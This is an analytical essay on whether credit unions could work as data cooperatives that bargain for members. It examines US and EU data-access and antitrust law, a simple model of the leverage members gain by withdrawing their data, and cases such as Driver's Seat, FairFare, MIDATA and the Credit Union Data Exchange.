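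Trade unions are also protected from antitrust law, which normally prevents independent sellers from agreeing on prices or jointly refusing to deal. The Clayton Act of 1914 protects labour and farm organisations, and the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers market their products together. Courts read the farm exemption narrowly. In 1978 the Supreme Court denied it to an association of chicken producers because some members did too little of the farming themselves to count as farmers.

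Neither exemption fits a data cooperative, though it would not always need one. Groups of buyers can usually negotiate discounts lawfully if they do not dominate a market. The legal risk would be greater if members acted as sellers and withheld their data until companies met their price. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. People who use a free app are not competing businesses as those lawyers were, and a demand for better privacy is not obviously a price. The risk is therefore uncertain, but a credit union's lawyers would have to consider it.

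Ride-share drivers, the main example in the May paper, show how new laws can close such a gap. Companies usually treat them as independent contractors, who have no right to bargain under the 1935 act and could break antitrust law by fixing their fares together. Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California's legislature in 2025 created systems in which drivers can choose a union and the companies must negotiate with it. Drivers who wanted to bargain over their data would do better to start with these systems than with a credit union, but nothing similar exists for passengers.

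### Getting the data in the United States

A cooperative could do a lot without bargaining rights if the law helped it collect members' data. The request for 10,000 hospital records that Pentland described to Walsh is a good test of whether it does. American health privacy law normally gives a hospital 30 days to provide a patient with her records and limits the charge to a reasonable, cost-based fee. The patient can also direct the hospital to send an electronic copy to someone else.

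The law requires each patient to authorise her own request, even when 10,000 apply through a cooperative. Since a federal court ruling in 2020, the limit on fees has applied only when a patient asks for her own copy, so a hospital could charge a cooperative more than it could charge the same 10,000 patients. The patients could avoid the higher fees by requesting the records themselves and uploading them, while the cooperative supplied the forms and chased late replies. The cooperative would then be useful as an organiser, but the hospital would face a less dramatic demand than Pentland suggests. Federal health privacy rules would also generally stop protecting the records once the credit union received them, because those rules cover health providers, insurers and their contractors.

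For most other data, people depend on state law. About 20 states have general privacy statutes, which typically let residents get a copy of their data from larger companies. California also lets an authorised agent make the request, though the company may ask for signed permission and check the person's identity. Several other states let an agent act only to opt someone out of targeted advertising or the sale of their data.

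California's rules seriously hinder pooling because an authorised agent may use a person's information only to fulfil her request, verify the request or prevent fraud. A cooperative that collected driving records as an agent could not analyse them to negotiate a discount. Again, it would be safer for each member to obtain her own copy and deposit it with the cooperative under a separate agreement.

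Financial records ought to be the easiest case for a credit union. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement it. Banks, card companies and larger credit unions would have had to send the data free to a third party the customer authorised. The third party could have used the data only as reasonably necessary for the service the customer requested, could not have sold it, and would have needed new permission every year. A cooperative could perhaps have met those terms by making pooled analysis the service members signed up for.

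Banks sued, and the bureau changed its position under new leadership. In August 2025 it reopened the rule and asked, among other things, whether a consumer's "representative" should mean only someone with fiduciary duties to the consumer. That reading would exclude many financial apps but might favour a data cooperative. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule while the agency reconsidered it.

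### Europe's rules for data cooperatives

European law gives a cooperative more legal means of collecting data. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and, where technically feasible, to have some of it sent directly to another organisation. This second right, called portability, covers data people provided with their consent or under a contract. Regulators interpret this to include data a service observed, such as a location history, but not the conclusions a company drew from it. A cooperative could therefore use portability to gather records of drivers' journeys, but not the scores a platform had calculated for them.

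The Digital Markets Act of 2022 strengthens portability by requiring the largest platforms to give users, and third parties that users authorise, free and continuous access to data that the users provide or generate. This access comes closest to the automatic copying that Pentland describes, and it does not require a new request each time.

The EU has also written data cooperatives into law. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates organisations that connect people with those who want to use their data. It defines data cooperatives partly by their aim of negotiating terms for members before they consent to the use of their data. These organisations must act in people's best interests and may not use the data for their own purposes. They must also provide the service through a separate legal entity, so a European credit union could not run a data vault as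 part of its existing business. Fink notes that public registers of these intermediaries are meant to build trust.

The act recognises data cooperatives as negotiators, which American law does not, but it does not require companies to negotiate with them. Members also keep their individual rights and cannot sign them away, so a majority vote cannot replace each person's consent.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Data Governance Act and moving a lighter, voluntary version of its rules on intermediaries into the Data Act. This would barely affect a cooperative's bargaining power, because registering as an intermediary never gave it any. Another part of the package could matter more, because it would let companies refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A platform facing thousands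 of requests from a cooperative that wanted better terms would have an obvious reason to claim abuse.

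## Whether pooling data gives members bargaining power

Since no American law would make a technology company negotiate, a data cooperative would need something the company could not do without. Credit unions had about 100 million members when Pentland made his proposal, and he argued that so many people acting together would be powerful. By the end of 2025 they had 144.7 million, according to NCUA's *Quarterly Credit Union Data Summary 2025 Q4*, but those members were spread across 4,287 separate institutions. That is an average of about 34,000 each, so it would take almost 1,500 average-sized credit unions to assemble a group of 50 million.

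A data cooperative could threaten to withhold its members' data. It could also make the much stronger threat of moving its members to a competitor. Pentland gave Walsh the example of 10 to 20 million people joining a rival to Instagram "overnight".

### What a company loses when people withdraw

A simple formula shows why. It is only an illustration and does not come from Pentland. Suppose that the data of n people is worth this much to a company:

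value = V × n ÷ (n + k)

V is the most that data of this kind could ever be worth, and k is the number of people whose data would give the company half of V. The first few people add a lot. Later ones add less, because the company has already seen many people like them. If a share w of the people withdraw, the company loses this fraction of the value it had:

fraction lost = w × k ÷ ((1 − w) × n + k)

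A national platform might have 100 million users and a k of one million, while an app with 1,000 drivers in one city might have a k of 1,000.

| Share who withdraw | Loss to the national platform | Loss to the city app |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | 33% |
| 90% | 8% | 82% |
| 99% | 50% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If half the users leave, the national platform loses almost none of the value of its data, while the city app loses a third. Both lose all of it if everyone leaves, but the national platform keeps at least half until 99 million people have left.

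It would also be hard to keep that many people out. Under the formula, one more person's data adds about V × k ÷ (n + k)², which grows as others leave. After a complete withdrawal from the national platform, the first person's data to return would be worth about 10,000 times as much as a single user's was before, so the company could afford to pay her very well to come back. In the city, the first returning driver's data would be worth only four times as much as before.

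The formula supports Pentland on one point. If the national platform paid each user only for the value her own data added, the 100 million users would together receive about 1% of their data's total value. They could ask for far more by bargaining as one group, but only if almost all of them joined and stayed.

Bargaining by withdrawal therefore looks most promising for a group that a company cannot easily replace and that can sign up nearly everyone in it, such as drivers in one city or patients with a rare disease. A large total membership helps much less. The formula also simplifies real data. The value of k depends on the question, since a navigation app needs only a few phones to detect a jam on a motorway but many more to cover the side streets. An advertiser who wants to know what one particular woman will buy may find other people's records a poor substitute for hers.

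### Moving members to a competitor

The same formula supports Pentland's Instagram example much better. If 10 million people left the national platform, it would lose about 0.1% of the value of its data. A newcomer that gained those 10 million would go from nothing to 91% of V, compared with 99% for the established platform. Walsh calls the newcomer's difficulty the "cold start problem", which is the problem a large cooperative is best placed to solve. Pentland compared this with how credit unions can already move large sums of money quickly.

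Data is only part of what keeps people on Instagram, though. They also stay because their friends are there, and 10 million credit union members scattered across the country might not find their friends on the new app. A credit union whose members share a workplace or a town might do better, because it could move whole groups of friends at once. Losing these members' attention would hurt the old platform more than losing their data, since it sells advertising and people who leave don't see its ads.

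*From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (Malchik and Feigenbaum, 2022) describes a way to redirect attention without asking anyone to quit. A cooperative labels web pages that have features its members dislike, such as cookie banners. Software on a member's computer then moves those pages down her search results, which gives publishers who want the visitors back a reason to change their pages. Malchik and Feigenbaum built a working search tool, but whether publishers would respond depends on how many people use it.

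Malchik and Feigenbaum draw on work by Nicholas Vincent and others that describes three kinds of "data leverage". Users can withhold or delete their data, feed a company false data, or give their data to an organisation they support. Pentland's rival to Instagram would benefit from the last.

### When other people's data gives you away

Withholding data has a further weakness, which economists call a data externality. One person's data reveals something about others who did not share theirs. *Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, shows how this lowers prices. In its simplest example, a platform offers to buy data from two very similar users. The first cares little about privacy and sells. The platform can now predict the second user almost perfectly, so she has little privacy left to protect and will accept almost nothing for her data, even if she originally valued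 her privacy very highly. Her data also reveals the first user, so the platform can buy that user's data for almost nothing too.

A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people do not care about privacy. Acemoglu and his co-authors also found that competition between platforms does not necessarily solve the problem, which weakens the case that a rival to Instagram would restore lost privacy.

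A cooperative could solve the problem in the two-person example. If both users joined and refused to sell separately, the platform would learn nothing about either and would have to make a serious offer. The problem remains if only the second user joins. Duncan (2023) notes in *Data protection beyond data rights* that companies can infer the preferences of people who opt out by comparing them with similar people who did not. A credit union member who withholds her data gains little if her neighbours bank elsewhere and keep sharing theirs.

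Pentland's point that data is valuable only in aggregate is a weak reason to expect concessions from companies, because a company that already has data from many people can manage without some of it.

Salomé Viljoen, an American legal scholar, raises a more basic objection in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that the law focuses on the relation between a person and the company that collects her data, and neglects the relations that data creates among people. In one of her examples, Adam uploads pictures of his tattoo to a website, and the police use a system built on such pictures to detain Ben, who has a similar tattoo. Paying Adam or asking for his consent would do nothing for Ben. Viljoen therefore wants public, democratic institutions to decide what data may be collected and for what purposes, considering everyone affected.

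Divya Siddarth, a political economist who was then at Microsoft, starts from a similar premise and supports cooperatives. She argues in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that an email concerns its sender and everyone who receives it, so rights over data should be collective, and cooperatives are the right bodies to negotiate over it. She also wants shared public infrastructure for data, of which cooperatives would be one part.

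Viljoen's objection is harder for Pentland to answer than the economists'. A bigger cooperative would reduce the externality in Acemoglu's model, but a cooperative of any size is accountable only to its members. Suppose members traded their driving records for cheaper car insurance, and the insurer used what it learned to charge more to outsiders who drove at similar hours. More bargaining power would get the members a better discount but wouldn't help the outsiders. Siddarth's cooperatives would have the same problem unless public rules limited the deals they could make.

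### Bargaining with AI developers

Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) that journalists, researchers and creative professionals should bargain jointly with AI developers over the use of their work. They fear that AI products will otherwise take away the income that pays for such work, reducing the supply of good information for everyone, including AI developers. They call for tools that estimate how much a body of data contributes to an AI system, and for public policy to support trusted organisations that represent the producers.

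These producers are in a better bargaining position than most credit union members, because a developer may find no close substitute for a specialist archive but is unlikely to miss one household's card payments. A writer whose blog is one page among billions has as little leverage as a single user on the national platform, and needs a very large coalition.

The formula also assumes that companies lose data when people withdraw it, but they usually keep it, along with any AI model they have already trained on it. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is technically difficult. People's remaining leverage depends on how fast the data goes out of date. Fares and news do so within days, so a company that relies on them needs a continuing supply, which people can threaten to cut off. Threatening to withhold a ten-year-old novel from a developer that has already trained on it gives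 very little leverage.

Legal claims can cover data that a company has already taken. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors acted as a group, but their bargaining power came from copyright law and the damages a court might have awarded. Copyright does not protect facts such as where a person went or what she bought, which make up much of what Pentland's cooperative would hold.

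### What working data cooperatives have won

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, most resembled the city drivers in the example. Its free app recorded drivers' hours, mileage and pay across companies such as Uber and Lyft, and showed them when and where they earned most. It grew from 2,000 users in September 2021 to more than 5,000 in December 2022, according to Orchi's *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*. Users could become members, who shared any profits and could serve on an elected board. The cooperative sold aggregate data to local governments, as Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported, and also relied on backers including the Rockefeller Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network.

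Orchi, writing for the Rockefeller Foundation, says drivers reported an average income rise of 13%, but she gives no comparison with drivers who did not use the app. She reports work with city officials on transport planning but no terms won from Uber or Lyft. The app covered more than 30 cities, with an average of about 170 users in each, probably too few for their departure to matter much to either company.

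In March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat as in a phase of "Reflection and introspection", with finding funding among its challenges. Later that year, *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described it as now under the Workers' Algorithm Observatory (WAO), a research group at Princeton University. The app continues as *WAO Driver's Seat*, a free tool whose users can contribute their records to research.

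The same group helped a Colorado drivers' union win a transparency law with data from far fewer people. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group worked with the union to collect records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers and measure the "take rate", the share of a passenger's fare that the platform keeps. The union had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The bill became law in 2024, when the union had figures of its own.

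Colorado law now requires Uber and Lyft to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The companies must also tell drivers the destination and expected pay before they accept a trip, and give data to the state twice a year, according to *Building on Colorado's Success*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The law sets no minimum pay and doesn't limit the share of the fare the companies keep.

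Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace any phrase in the law to their data. Their evidence of the data's influence is an interview with two of the union's organisers. Extreme cases, such as trips where the platform kept 80% or more, were often more useful than averages, which were sometimes awkward because drivers had believed that the platforms took more than they actually did.

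Still, the case of the 45 Uber drivers is the best evidence that pooled data can change how a company treats people. The drivers could have withdrawn all their records without Uber noticing. Their data mattered because it gave lawmakers a reason to act, which fits Pentland's remark that workers won their great victories by changing the law. The case also suggests that a cooperative may need a convincing sample more than a large membership.

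The European examples concern health. Trebor Scholz and Igor Calzada described two of them in Public Seminar in April 2021. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative started in 2015, lets members store copies of their medical records and genomes and decide who may use them. A member could share everything with her doctor, only her medical and dietary data with a cancer institute, and nothing with a drug company. Any income from the data goes to public research. Salus, a non-profit cooperative founded in Barcelona in 2017, aims to give people control of their health records while making it easier to share them with researchers.

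Scholz and Calzada give no membership figures for either cooperative and mention no concession from a company. The power they describe is each member's right to refuse, which she could use without belonging to a cooperative, though MIDATA makes it easier to use. Both cooperatives were active when Scholz and Calzada wrote. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) later lists Salus's co-founder, Javier Creus, in a new network of people working on data cooperatives, but that is little evidence of whether Salus itself is thriving.

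Of these, MIDATA looks most like Pentland's design, with its member-controlled data stores and fiduciary duty, but it began four years before his proposal. Salus also predates the proposal. Driver's Seat grew out of co-founder Hays Witt's background in labour organising, and FairFare out of the Colorado union's campaign. Malchik and Feigenbaum point out that two computer scientists, Katrina Ligett and Kobbi Nissim, developed a plan for data co-ops independently of Pentland and Hardjono. Only MIT's software pilots clearly follow Pentland's design.

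Pentland's later work has moved towards smaller groups. *Unlocking the Power of Digital Commons* (Bühler, Calzada and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, proposes data cooperatives for local communities and small businesses. Such groups resemble the city drivers more than the 100 million, although a small town's residents are still a small share of any national platform's users.

### How credit unions responded

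Pentland told Walsh that the idea had not caught on, even though several states had asked credit unions to look into it, because "credit unions are conservative." Some people in the industry had similar ideas. In May 2019, Filson suggested in *The New Capital* that credit unions could become trusted fiduciaries for members' information and let members share their financial data safely with outside companies. He did not mention Pentland or propose collective bargaining.

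Scholz and Calzada doubt that credit unions are the right choice. Critics say credit unions have low participation and have drifted from cooperative principles, and many members notice little difference from a bank. A withdrawal of data would depend on the commitment that such members lack. Scholz and Calzada prefer small local cooperatives that work together, and warn that a dominant cooperative may behave no better than any other monopoly.

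Credit unions have since begun to pool data, but for their own use. In 2023 the analytics company Trellance, the Filene Research Institute, which studies credit unions, and several credit unions formed a service organisation called the Credit Union Data Exchange (CUDX). It came out of Filene's research centre on data analytics, according to Filene's *Webinar*. Participating credit unions contribute records about their members, CUDX removes identifying details, and the credit unions use the combined data to compare their performance and predict what customers will want.

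Approved investors, retailers and technology companies can buy access to the data. In a case study published by Nicole and colleagues, Filene's head of research explains that the income covers CUDX's costs and the credit unions share the rest. Credit union executives make up the whole board. Members might benefit through better rates or services, but they do not negotiate the sales, and monetising data was not Hardjono and Pentland's aim.

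CUDX has at least struck a bargain with one company, Trellance, which agreed to fund a year's free access for the first credit unions to join, according to CU Times' *Credit Union Data Exchange Partners With Trellance to Expand Data Access* (2025). In return, Trellance could read the data, but not alter or sell it, and could market its services to the participants. Since Trellance had helped to found the exchange, the deal does not show that pooled data can persuade a reluctant company to bargain.

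The pool then covered more than four million members. *Who Goes First?*, a CUDX presentation from September 2026, gives a target of over five million, or about 3% of all credit union members. It describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which credit unions hesitate to join until the data is more useful, but the data becomes more useful only when they join. If institutions with a financial incentive are this slow to pool anonymised records, persuading their members to hand over medical and location data would presumably take much longer.

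CUltivate, an AI venture that Filene and two partners launched in February 2026, is even further from Pentland's plan. It offers credit unions an AI model trained on material from their own industry, and they are meant to own most of the company, as CU Times (2026) reported. Employees use it for tasks such as checking regulations and comparing vendors. Its chief executive, Anthony Volpe, said in The Credit Union Connection's *Inside Cultivate* (2026) that credit unions could choose how much data to contribute, if any, and that he expected no interface for members for some time. He also defended the caution that had frustrated Pentland, saying that credit union leaders are looking after their members' money and data.
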